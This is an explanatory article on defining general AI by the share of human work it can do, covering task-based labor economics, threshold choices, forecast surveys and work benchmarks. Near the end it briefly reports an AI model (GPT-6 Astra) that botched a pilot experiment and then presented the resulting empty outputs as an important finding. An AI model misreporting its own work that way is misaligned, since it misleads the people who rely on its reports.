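# Defining general AI by the share of human work it can do: capability thresholds and task-based labor economics

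## Background: general AI and the economics of tasks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across the great majority of cognitive tasks. Many definitions are about work. The standard example is in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The idea is older. According to *AGI*, a primer from METR, a research group that tests AI models, a 1997 paper on international security described AI that could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. METR itself reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the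 company's AGI mission in *Our principles* (2026) without defining AGI.

Work is a convenient measure for defining general AI because intelligence has no agreed unit. Employers pay for work, statistical agencies record who does it and at what wage, and an observer can check whether a machine did a job without deciding whether it understood anything. But a definition based on work must specify how to count it, since "most economically valuable work" could mean most kinds of work, most working hours or most of the wage bill. Such a definition needs a figure for task coverage, meaning the share of human tasks, under a stated weighting, that AI can do to a stated standard. It also needs a capability threshold, the level of ability at which AI satisfies the definition or triggers some action.

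OpenAI wrote in the same charter that it expected AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI". This could be a problem for laws or contracts tied to general AI, because AI that can do only part of human work might displace many workers before any system counts as general. Economists have studied a version of this problem for decades, mostly without AGI in mind, because machines have always taken over some work and left the rest.

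### How the task model works

The task model starts with a list of the tasks that production requires, whereas older economic models assumed that new technology makes a whole class of workers, or all machines, more productive at everything. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives the example of a smartphone. Bringing one to market involves designing it, making the chip, battery and screen, assembling the parts, checking quality, managing inventory, and advertising, shipping and selling the phone. Labor can do each of these tasks, and so can capital if the technology exists. Capital here covers machines, software and the computers that run AI.

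Firms give each task to whichever of the two does it more cheaply. Let *w* be the hourly wage and *r* the hourly rental price of a machine. In an hour the worker completes *h* units of the task and the machine completes *m* units. One unit then costs *w/h* from the worker and *r/m* from the machine, so the machine gets the task when

*r/m* < *w/h*, or equivalently *m/h* > *r/w*.

The machine's productivity relative to the worker's must exceed the machine's price relative to the worker's wage. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses this rule with one extra term for the general growth of workers' productivity.

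Suppose a property lawyer earns $60 an hour, an AI system rents for $20 an hour, and both do work of the same quality. The price ratio *r/w* is one third.

| Task | Lawyer, units per hour | AI, units per hour | Lawyer's cost per unit | AI's cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a contract | 2 | 1 | $30 | $20 |
| Negotiating a clause | 1 | 0.25 | $60 | $80 |
| Inspecting a property | 1 | 0 | $60 | impossible |

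An employer may give contract reviews to an AI that works at half a lawyer's speed because the AI is cheaper. An employer may also keep a worker on a task that a machine does faster because the machine costs too much. OpenAI's test of whether AI outperforms people can therefore give a different result from the employer's test of whether AI is cheaper, even for the same task. The employer's test determines whether work moves from people to machines.

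Prices alone can change which tasks the AI does. If the rental price dropped to $12, the AI could negotiate a clause for $48, and the firm would use it for that task too. If the lawyer earned only $30, a human review would cost $15 and the firm would have no reason to use the AI at all.

The other half of the model concerns how the tasks add up to total output. The usual formula is

Y = [ Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) · yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1)),

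where yᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done, ωᵢ is that task's initial share of spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution across tasks. The elasticity measures how easily the economy replaces one task's output with another's. When one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of about zero, because a cheap left shoe is no use without a right one. Two brands of petrol have a very high one.

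Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, which makes tasks closer to complements than to substitutes. In an economy with only two tasks, each accounting for half of all spending, the formula implies that output would only double if the first task became free and unlimited while the second stayed as it was. With σ above one, output could grow without limit.

Economists do not agree on the number, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that estimates fall on both sides of one. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, need a value above one because firms in their model would otherwise have no reason to adopt every new task. This requirement follows from their assumptions, so it carries less weight than an estimate from data.

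### Where the model came from

Nakamura and Zeira trace the first model of this kind to David Champernowne in 1961. Joseph Zeira's own 1998 version placed it inside a theory of economic growth. In that version, firms adopt a machine only where wages are high enough to justify it. When machines take over some tasks, workers in the remaining tasks have more capital to work with, which raises their productivity and pay. The model also implied that workers' share of national income would go to zero in the long run, which does not fit the historical record.

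Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, applied the task-based approach to data. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. They then combined job descriptions from a US government dictionary of occupations with employment records for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, American workers did less routine work and more nonroutine work, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest. In their model, the falling price of computers drives this shift.

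"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a check as examples of nonroutine tasks. Machines now do both. The paper's model has held up much better than its list of things machines cannot do, and anyone who writes such a list into a threshold for general AI should expect it to become outdated too.

In 2011, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor built a version of the task model with low-, middle- and high-skilled workers, and distinguished between machines that take over tasks and technology that makes workers better at them. In 2018, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added the creation of new tasks for people. New tasks can keep up workers' share of income while automation continues, which fixed the flaw in Zeira's model. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they used industry data to estimate how fast the US economy had been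 losing and gaining tasks for workers.

### What machines do to workers' tasks

In automation, a machine does the task itself. A cash machine, for example, counts out banknotes as a bank teller once did. Autor and colleagues pointed out that it cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation, yet it took over much of the teller's work. In augmentation, technology makes the worker who does the task more productive, as a better drill does for a builder. Korinek and colleagues assume that both forms lower the cost of a task by the same amount, so the first-order productivity gain is the same. The two differ in who performs the task, and therefore in who gets paid for it.

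Acemoglu and colleagues warn against concluding that augmentation is good for workers and automation is bad for them. Suppose a new drill lets a builder make twice as many holes in an hour, and the price of a hole halves as a result. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 and the rest of the economy is held fixed, customers want about 41 percent more holes, which builders can drill in about 29 percent fewer hours. Wages for drilling can then fall, even though no machine replaced anybody.

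Displacement is the loss of workers' tasks to machines. Computers, for example, took over much of the calculating done by bookkeepers and the call connecting done by telephone operators. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks for workers, such as the programming and systems integration that computers required. If automation removes ten tasks from a group of workers and four new ones appear, net displacement is six tasks.

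Both displacement and reinstatement show up in American data. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of US workers, defined by traits such as education, age and sex, between 1980 and 2016. A group that lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation saw its wages fall 12 percent relative to other groups, while 10 percent more new tasks went with an 8.5 percent relative gain. These relative figures leave out any effect automation had on everyone's wages by making the whole economy more productive, so they cannot show that the losing groups ended up poorer than they would have been without it. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that displacement had sped up and reinstatement had weakened over the three decades before their study, and that these changes, together with slower productivity growth, accounted for the slower growth of employment.

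The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and electricity, and $60 goes to the bakers and $40 to the owners, its labor share is 60 percent. Korinek and colleagues use the same figure for the whole economy before AI. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labor share, so wages can stay flat in a growing economy. If output per worker rises 10 percent while the labor share drops from 60 to 54 percent, the average wage falls about 1 percent.

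### What AI can do, what it is cheaper to have it do, and what it does

The task model distinguishes three quantities that public debate about AI and jobs often conflates. Feasible automation is the work AI can do, profitable automation is the work it can do more cheaply than people, and actual automation is the work firms use it for.

Suppose the property lawyer divides their time equally among the three tasks in the table. AI can review contracts and negotiate clauses, so two thirds of the work is feasible. Only the reviews are cheaper with AI, so one third is profitable. If law firms have so far handed over 40 percent of their contract reviews, AI does about 13 percent of the work. A journalist could truthfully report any of these numbers as "the share of legal work AI can take over", though the largest is five times the smallest.

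Definitions of general AI are nearly always about which tasks AI can feasibly do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses a task model to express this. Each task is described by the amount of computing it requires, which is infinite if computing cannot do the task. AGI arrives when this amount is finite for every task, though it may still be very large. Restrepo stresses that AGI in this sense does not make it "practical or efficient to automate everything", and firms may do better to leave some tasks to people and use their computing power elsewhere.

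Less work is automated than would be profitable because people don't use AI for all the work it could do. The share they do use it for is called diffusion. In the middle scenario of three that Korinek and colleagues built for the start of 2030, AI lowers costs on 30 percent of the economy's tasks, and firms use it for 40 percent of the work in those tasks. Firms therefore use AI for 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percent, of all work. Not all of this use displaces workers, because some of it is augmentation, in which a person still does the task.

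Workers lose tasks when AI is actually used to do them, and more general systems are not necessarily used more. A narrow system that can do 30 percent of tasks, and does 80 percent of the work in them, performs 24 percent of all work. A far more general system that can do 90 percent of tasks, but is so expensive or so new that it does only 10 percent of the work in them, performs 9 percent. The model therefore allows for large displacement before general AI. Whether this is likely depends on the actual values of these shares, and on how much new tasks and growing demand for the remaining human work offset the displacement.

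Anyone who sets a threshold, or judges whether AI has crossed one, therefore has a series of decisions to make, roughly in this order:

1. Which tasks count, what weight each one gets, and how well AI must do them. The human standard for comparison, or performance bar, might be the median worker or a top professional.
2. How to measure the share of those tasks that AI can do now.
3. How to get from tasks to whole jobs and firms, given that most jobs mix tasks AI can do with tasks it cannot.
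4. How much extra output to expect from a given partial coverage.
5. How many jobs that coverage would cost, and what it would do to wages.
6. Whether the same reasoning still holds once AI can do every task.
7. Which labor-market data would confirm or contradict the predictions.
8. Which threshold to use when the concern is dangerous AI.
9. Which threshold to use when the purpose is to trigger an economic policy or a clause in a contract.

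## Choosing which tasks count and how well AI must do them

Besides how to weight tasks, OpenAI's definition leaves open whether physical work counts and which year's economy the list of tasks should describe. It also doesn't specify which people AI has to outperform, what it may cost or how much human help it may have. Other definitions of general AI settle some of these points in different ways.

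Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a prominent alternative in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper grades AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. Its "Competent AGI" level requires a system to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

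AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016 about when machines will outperform people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the two wordings the surveys use. One asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

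The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the most detailed wording. It presents the views of a standing panel of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records. The institute asked about a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

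| Choice | OpenAI: charter | Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Grace and colleagues: every task | Grace and colleagues: every occupation | Forecasting Research Institute: 2026 milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of tasks | Economically valuable work | Wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | All tasks | All occupations | Non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations |
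| Share required | Most | Most, with no figure | All | All | 90% in every occupation |
| Weights | Economic value, with no measure given | Not stated | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Not stated |
| Year of the list | Not stated | None; testers keep adding tasks | Not stated | Not stated | 2025, for human performance |
| Performance bar | "Humans" | Median skilled adult | "Human workers" | "Human workers" | 90th-percentile professional |
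| Cost limit | None | None | Below human cost | Below human cost | Five times human cost |
| Autonomy | "Highly autonomous" | Graded separately | Unaided | Unaided | Not stated |

Task weights don't affect either AI Impacts wording, because AI that can do everything has full coverage whatever the weights. They matter for every threshold below 100 percent, and none of these definitions includes a method for setting them.

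### The set of tasks and their weights

Most definitions of general AI leave out physical work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, says the common definitions lost their connection with the physical world because robotics progressed slowly and machines kept struggling to handle objects. Morris and colleagues say physical skill makes a system more general, but they don't require it. They also suspect that OpenAI did not have physical work in mind, because the company shut down its robotics division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since a company can define a goal more broadly than its current research.

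The AI Impacts surveys make a smaller exception. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore any aspect of work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* also excludes certain types of art for this reason. AI could therefore pass the "every task" test while some people still earn a living from work that customers want a human to do.

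OpenAI's focus on economic value creates a different gap. Morris and colleagues point out that some tasks people associate with intelligence, including those that need artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. Raising one's own children is one example. A threshold meant to track jobs can ignore unpaid work, but the omission is more serious if the threshold is meant to track intelligence.

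Once the set of tasks is fixed, whether AI has crossed the threshold can depend on how the tasks are weighted. In a hypothetical economy with three occupations and one AI system, everyone works the same hours, and the workers in each occupation divide their time equally among its tasks.

| Occupation | Tasks on the list | Tasks AI can do | Workers | Annual pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records clerk | 20 | 18 | 80 | $40,000 |
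| Electrician | 10 | 2 | 80 | $70,000 |
| Trial lawyer | 10 | 4 | 40 | $180,000 |

Counted by number, AI can do 24 of the 40 tasks, or 60 percent. To weight by hours, multiply each occupation's workers by the share of their tasks that AI can do:

(80 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.4) / 200 = 104 / 200 = 52 percent.

To weight by wages, do the same with each occupation's total pay, in millions of dollars:

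(3.2 × 0.9 + 5.6 × 0.2 + 7.2 × 0.4) / 16 = 6.88 / 16 = 43 percent.

The same AI can do "most" work when tasks are counted equally or weighted by hours, but less than half when they are weighted by wages. Weighting by wages gives the lowest figure because this AI is best at the work that pays least. If it were better at law than at filing, weighting by wages could give the highest figure.

Leaving out physical work changes the answer again. Without the electricians, coverage by wages rises from 43 to 55 percent, although the AI has not improved. Anyone who quotes coverage of "non-physical work" should therefore also say what share of the economy that work makes up.

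Another weakness of a simple count is that it depends on how finely the tasks are divided. If the compiler of the list merges the clerk's 20 tasks into 10 broader ones, of which AI can do nine, then AI covers 15 of 30 tasks, which is exactly half and no longer "most". The figures for hours and wages don't change, because the merged tasks keep the hours and pay of the originals. A count is therefore a poor basis for a law or a contract. It is better to weight tasks by hours if the concern is how many people could lose work, or by wages if the concern is the value of that work.

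This AI is also far from general. It can do well under 90 percent of the tasks in two of the three occupations, so it would fail any test that requires broad competence in each occupation. Yet it could do the work that takes up more than half of all working hours, and nine tenths of the clerks' hours.

### The year of the task list

The list of tasks needs a date because the work people do changes over time. *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (ParrotRobot, 2025), a series of posts on the discussion site LessWrong, uses farm machines to criticize OpenAI's definition. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and far fewer do now. If the list came from that earlier time and weighted tasks by hours, modern farm machines might well cover most human work, but nobody would say that they do most of the valuable work in England today.

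Food became cheap, farm work shrank as a share of the economy, and people moved into other work. These shifts changed the denominator of task coverage, which is the total value of all the work on the list, so coverage fell even though the machines did not get worse.

The formula for output in the task model shows how far it can move. Suppose AI can do tasks that account for a share *a* of all spending today, and the price of those tasks then falls to a fraction *p* of its old level relative to everything else. Their new share of spending is

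a · p^(1−σ) / [ a · p^(1−σ) + (1 − a) ],

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution across tasks. Take *a* as 60 percent, let the price fall to a hundredth, and set σ at 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use. The share of spending on those tasks drops from 60 to 13 percent. With σ at 2 it would rise to 99 percent, because buyers would switch to the cheap tasks in enormous quantities.

If the elasticity is below one, AI could pass a threshold of "most valuable work" and later fall back below it because AI had become cheaper. If the list of tasks were fixed in the first year, coverage would stay at 60 percent.

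ParrotRobot prefers a list of tasks that changes with the economy. AI would then count as doing most valuable work only if it could still do more than half of such work after the economy had adjusted, by which time more than half of national income would go to AI. This standard excludes the tractor, and it fits the idea of generality, since a general system should be able to take on new types of work as they appear.

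A commenter called robo disagreed in a reply to ParrotRobot. If someone in 1800 could ask the people of 2025 what share of their economy depended on mechanized farming, the answer would be tiny, as it would be for top hats, and the questioner might conclude that neither would matter much. Measuring by the values of 1800 would tell them far more about what was coming. Similarly, if AI did all remote work for almost nothing while human manual work stayed expensive, desk work would make up little of the economy, and a task list that followed the economy would show low coverage even after AI had replaced every office worker.

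ParrotRobot answered that nobody in such a world would say general AI had arrived, since AI still could not do most of what people did all day. A fixed list, by contrast, could reach 50 percent through half a century of ordinary software, without anything general ever appearing. This is a fair objection to fixed lists, but it also changes the denominator. ParrotRobot originally proposed counting all valuable work, whether people or machines did it, but here counts only the work people still do. Tasks drop off that kind of list as soon as firms automate them, so coverage can stay low through decades of automation.

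A fixed list of tasks also leaves out work that emerges after the list is made. AI could do every task on a 2025 list while people still had full-time jobs doing things that did not exist in 2025.

The list that follows the economy is better for judging whether AI is general, but the fixed list is better for judging displacement, because the people at risk hold the jobs that exist now, and their losses should not drop out of the figures when AI gets cheaper. A fixed list still needs replacing every few years. Statistical agencies have the same problem with the basket of goods behind a consumer price index, and a similar solution would work here. Publishing figures for both lists when the new one is introduced would show readers how much of any change came from AI and how much came from the change of list.

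### The human standard, the cost limit and the amount of help

The phrase "outperform humans" does not specify which humans. Morris and colleagues address this with percentiles of skilled adults. Their Competent level begins at the 50th percentile, Expert at the 90th and Exceptional at the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The comparison includes only people with the relevant skill, so a test of English writing leaves out adults who cannot write English. Todd supports this by noting that employers hire people who specialize in a job rather than picking people at random.

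OpenAI's definition gives no percentile. Morris and colleagues thought it best fitted their Exceptional level, which would mean performing as well as the top 1 percent of skilled adults. Todd takes it to mean that an employer would prefer to hire AI over a person for almost any job. The charter's wording allows either interpretation.

If a threshold is set high, job losses can begin before AI meets it. Suppose AI reviews contracts better than 60% of the lawyers who do this work. It passes a median test and fails a 90th-percentile one, but a law firm could already get better reviews by using it in place of any lawyer in that 60%. Morris and colleagues expected economic disruption and job displacement to become likely at the Expert level. The cost comparison in the task model is a reason to expect some of this sooner.

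The human standard also depends on which tools people use. A commenter on Todd's essay objected that a mathematician with pencil and paper is far more capable than one without, and more capable again with mathematical software. Morris and colleagues would choose the tools according to the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person driving a car with modern driver-assistance features, because that is the realistic alternative. If the tools include AI, the standard can change over time. AI may make a lawyer in 2035 much better at the job than a lawyer in 2025, which would raise the standard AI has to meet. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by using the performance of professionals in 2025.

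Limits on cost vary even more. Suppose a lawyer charges $30 to review a contract. The AI Impacts definitions require AI to do it for less than $30, while the Forecasting Research Institute would accept $150. Morris and colleagues set no limit, and neither does Restrepo, whose definition of AGI allows any finite amount of computing. AI that did every office task very well at four times the human price would meet the institute's milestone, but few employers would replace workers with it. A threshold meant to warn of displacement should require AI to cost no more than the worker.

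Autonomy is the hardest of these choices to define. The AI Impacts surveys ask about "unaided machines", and OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems". Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability because people may choose to use a very capable system only as a tool, for safety or for their own enjoyment. Their scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent.

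A strict rule on autonomy can hide large effects on work. Say a contract review takes a lawyer 30 minutes, and AI can produce a draft review that the lawyer checks in 10. Under that rule, AI covers none of this task, because a person still has to check the result. But the firm now needs a third of the lawyer's time for each contract, and unless it reviews three times as many contracts, it needs fewer hours of lawyers' work. In the task model this is augmentation, which a coverage figure for unaided AI leaves out.

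Morris and colleagues also argue that a definition should depend on what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it, since laws and social attitudes can delay the use of even capable AI. This makes sense for a definition of general AI, but not for a measure of job losses.

### Testing abilities instead of tasks

Some researchers define AGI by cognitive abilities instead of a list of work tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper adapts the tests psychologists use to measure human intelligence and scores AI on ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and memory. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

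OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information from experience.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one of several reasonable options. GPT-5 would have scored 52 percent if long-term memory storage counted double, and 63 percent if it did not count at all. They also warn that the total score can mislead, because a system with 90 percent overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do.

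The score excludes physical skills and the specialized know-how that particular jobs require, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that it does not directly predict automation. A well-educated adult could learn to be a tax accountant but could not do the job on the first morning. AI may instead know plenty of tax law but have no memory of last month's conversation with the client. A score of 57 percent also does not mean that AI can do 57 percent of tasks, because most tasks need several abilities together, and AI that lacks one of them may fail the whole task.

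Hendrycks and colleagues separately define Replacement AI as AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and cheaply than people, making human labor economically obsolete. They think it could arrive before or after AGI. They also reject definitions based on an economic result, such as the $100 billion in profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on, because a narrow technology like the iPhone can also earn billions. METR lists another such definition, 10 percent growth in world GDP.

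Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind have since proposed their own test of abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It covers ten mental faculties, which overlap only partly with the ten in *A Definition of AGI*. Attention and social cognition, for example, are separate faculties in the DeepMind test. For each faculty, testers would find the percentage of people that the AI outperforms. They would report a profile across all ten, which makes a zero on one faculty easier to see than it would be in a total score.

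The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, a much lower bar than the skilled adults of the earlier DeepMind framework. The median adult has never reviewed a commercial contract, so AI could beat most of the sample at reasoning and still be of no use to a law firm. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that tests of abilities cannot replace tests on real workflows, which can help predict economic impact. Tests of abilities are more useful for explaining why AI fails at a task, and so for guessing which other tasks it will fail at.

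### How the wording moves forecasts

The AI Impacts surveys show how much a definition can change a forecast. In fall 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent in 2047 when the question covered every task, and in 2116 when it covered every occupation.

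Respondents put the second milestone almost 70 years after the first, which is odd because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation.

The gap also appeared in surveys from other years. In the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 50 percent date for full automation of labor was 122 years away, while the date for every task was 2061. In 2022, the dates were 2164 for occupations and 2060 for tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier and the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, which still left them 69 years apart.

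Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Respondents may also have included physical work when thinking of occupations but not of tasks. Or they may have imagined firms adopting the machines, despite being told to consider only feasibility.

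The last two explanations would matter most to someone writing a threshold. They would mean that respondents made different choices, without saying so, about which tasks count and whether use matters, and that the 70-year gap partly reflects those choices. If the first two explanations are right, the gap comes largely from the questionnaire.

Even the form of the answer changed the forecast. Respondents who named the year in which they thought every task would have a 50 percent chance of being feasible put it 17 years away. When others instead gave probabilities for years that the survey team had chosen, their answers put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight to arrive at the 2047 date.

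The date when AI would count as general also depends on the share of tasks required. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about a fixed set of tasks, those that humans were then paid to do. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5 percent of them, and would be able to do 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. The median forecast gave even odds of reaching 90 percent in 25 years and 99 percent in 50. On these forecasts, AI would meet a 99 percent threshold 25 years later than a 90 percent threshold.

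Forecasts also vary with who is surveyed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI expected earlier dates, and were more certain of them, than people at the two broader AI conferences.

These surveys are old for a field that moves this fast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about its milestone between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance of reaching it before 2100. Assuming it is reached by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting events, also gave an 80 percent chance and, under the same assumption, expected it in 2047.

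People can easily drop the condition when they quote these dates. Someone who held the median expert's views would give the milestone a 40 percent chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and a 60 percent chance (0.8 × 0.75) by 2065. Their unconditional 50 percent date would fall between those years. The question also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such AI exists, so the answers are partly forecasts of what other experts will say. A footnote to the results describes the milestone as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile in the full definition.

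The panel's nearer forecasts may have been too slow. The median expert predicted that the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026 would be those that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

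## Measuring how much human work AI can do now

O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists nearly 19,000 tasks. Nobody has tested AI on all of them, so every figure for task coverage is an estimate from partial evidence. Researchers get this evidence in four ways: they rate which tasks AI could speed up, track what people already use AI for, grade AI's work on real assignments, and measure the length of the tasks AI can complete. Depending on the method, estimates for 2026 range from none of the tasks to about three quarters of them.

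### Ratings of exposure

Exposure is a rating of how much AI could affect an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone in that occupation uses it. The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). People familiar with language models sorted each O*NET task into one of three groups, and GPT-4 separately did the same.

- Direct exposure: a language model alone could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality.
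- Exposure through software: the model could do this only with extra software built around it, such as a tool that searches a firm's own documents.
- No exposure: neither would save that much time.

Suppose a paralegal has ten tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four others are exposed through software. The paralegal's exposure is 20 percent if only direct exposure counts, 60 percent if both kinds count, and 40 percent if the software tasks get half weight. A headline about "exposed" jobs could be based on any of these figures.

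Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could speed up about 15 percent of tasks in the United States by this much, and that extra software would raise the share to between 47 and 56 percent. About 80 percent of workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed.

None of these figures measures the share of work AI can do. A contract review can count as fully exposed even if a lawyer still has to check the AI's draft, while a task that AI makes 40 percent faster counts as unexposed. The raters also had to guess what future software would do. But their ratings cover the whole economy, including physical work, and no test of AI comes close to that coverage.

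### Observed use

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), by two economists at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added data on how people use Claude. Its measure, observed exposure, counts a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work often enough. Automated uses get full weight, and uses in which a person works alongside Claude get half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

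Observed exposure is far below theoretical exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but observed use of Claude covered 33 percent. Programmers scored highest, at about 75 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, were in occupations that scored zero. The economists built the measure to see whether employment was changing in the most affected occupations.

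Observed exposure is closer to a measure of actual automation than of what AI can feasibly do. A low score may mean that AI cannot do the work, that firms have not tried using AI for it, or that they use a model other than Claude. A high score doesn't prove that the work was good, because the data may include a request for Claude to draft a contract, for example, but not whether anyone signed it. To find out what AI can do, someone has to give it work and grade the results.

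### Tests on real work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the test closest to paid work. It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project is a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features, and another is an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are higher, about 29 hours and $600, because a few projects were very large.

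The team began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. It dropped categories that needed physical labor or took time to show results, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also dropped those whose output graders could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Forty-three categories remained, and the final projects came from 23 of them. Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

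The best AI system had an automation rate of 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. In July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, or 38 of 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and the news site The Decoder put Fable 5's result at 16.1 percent, a difference of less than one project.

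Some of the increase may come from better test conditions. The first systems had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. The systems tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. But more time and software cannot explain the whole rise. Brand and Burnham, who reviewed such tests for the research group Epoch AI, report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more of both than the first systems and still scored only 4 percent.

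The review *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) also covers two tests of office work. For one of them, GDPval, OpenAI chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers, all from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, which take a professional seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote for a possible client. Experts compare the AI's work with a human expert's and choose the better one or call it a tie. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of these comparisons and tied 14 percent, for a combined score of 74 percent.

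APEX-Agents is a set of 480 tasks from Mercor, a company that sells AI testing and training data. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks, which take an expert about two hours each. The AI gets a folder of files, many of them irrelevant. In one task, it must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, with another client's documents in the same folder. Another AI grades the answer against a list of facts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 30 percent. Because the task writers used language models to make the tasks harder, that score probably understates how well AI would do on ordinary work in a bank or law firm. The top scores on both tests also predate the strongest models of late 2026.

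Epoch AI has run a smaller test of AI models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Graders used a checklist of what Epoch would expect from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the items on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

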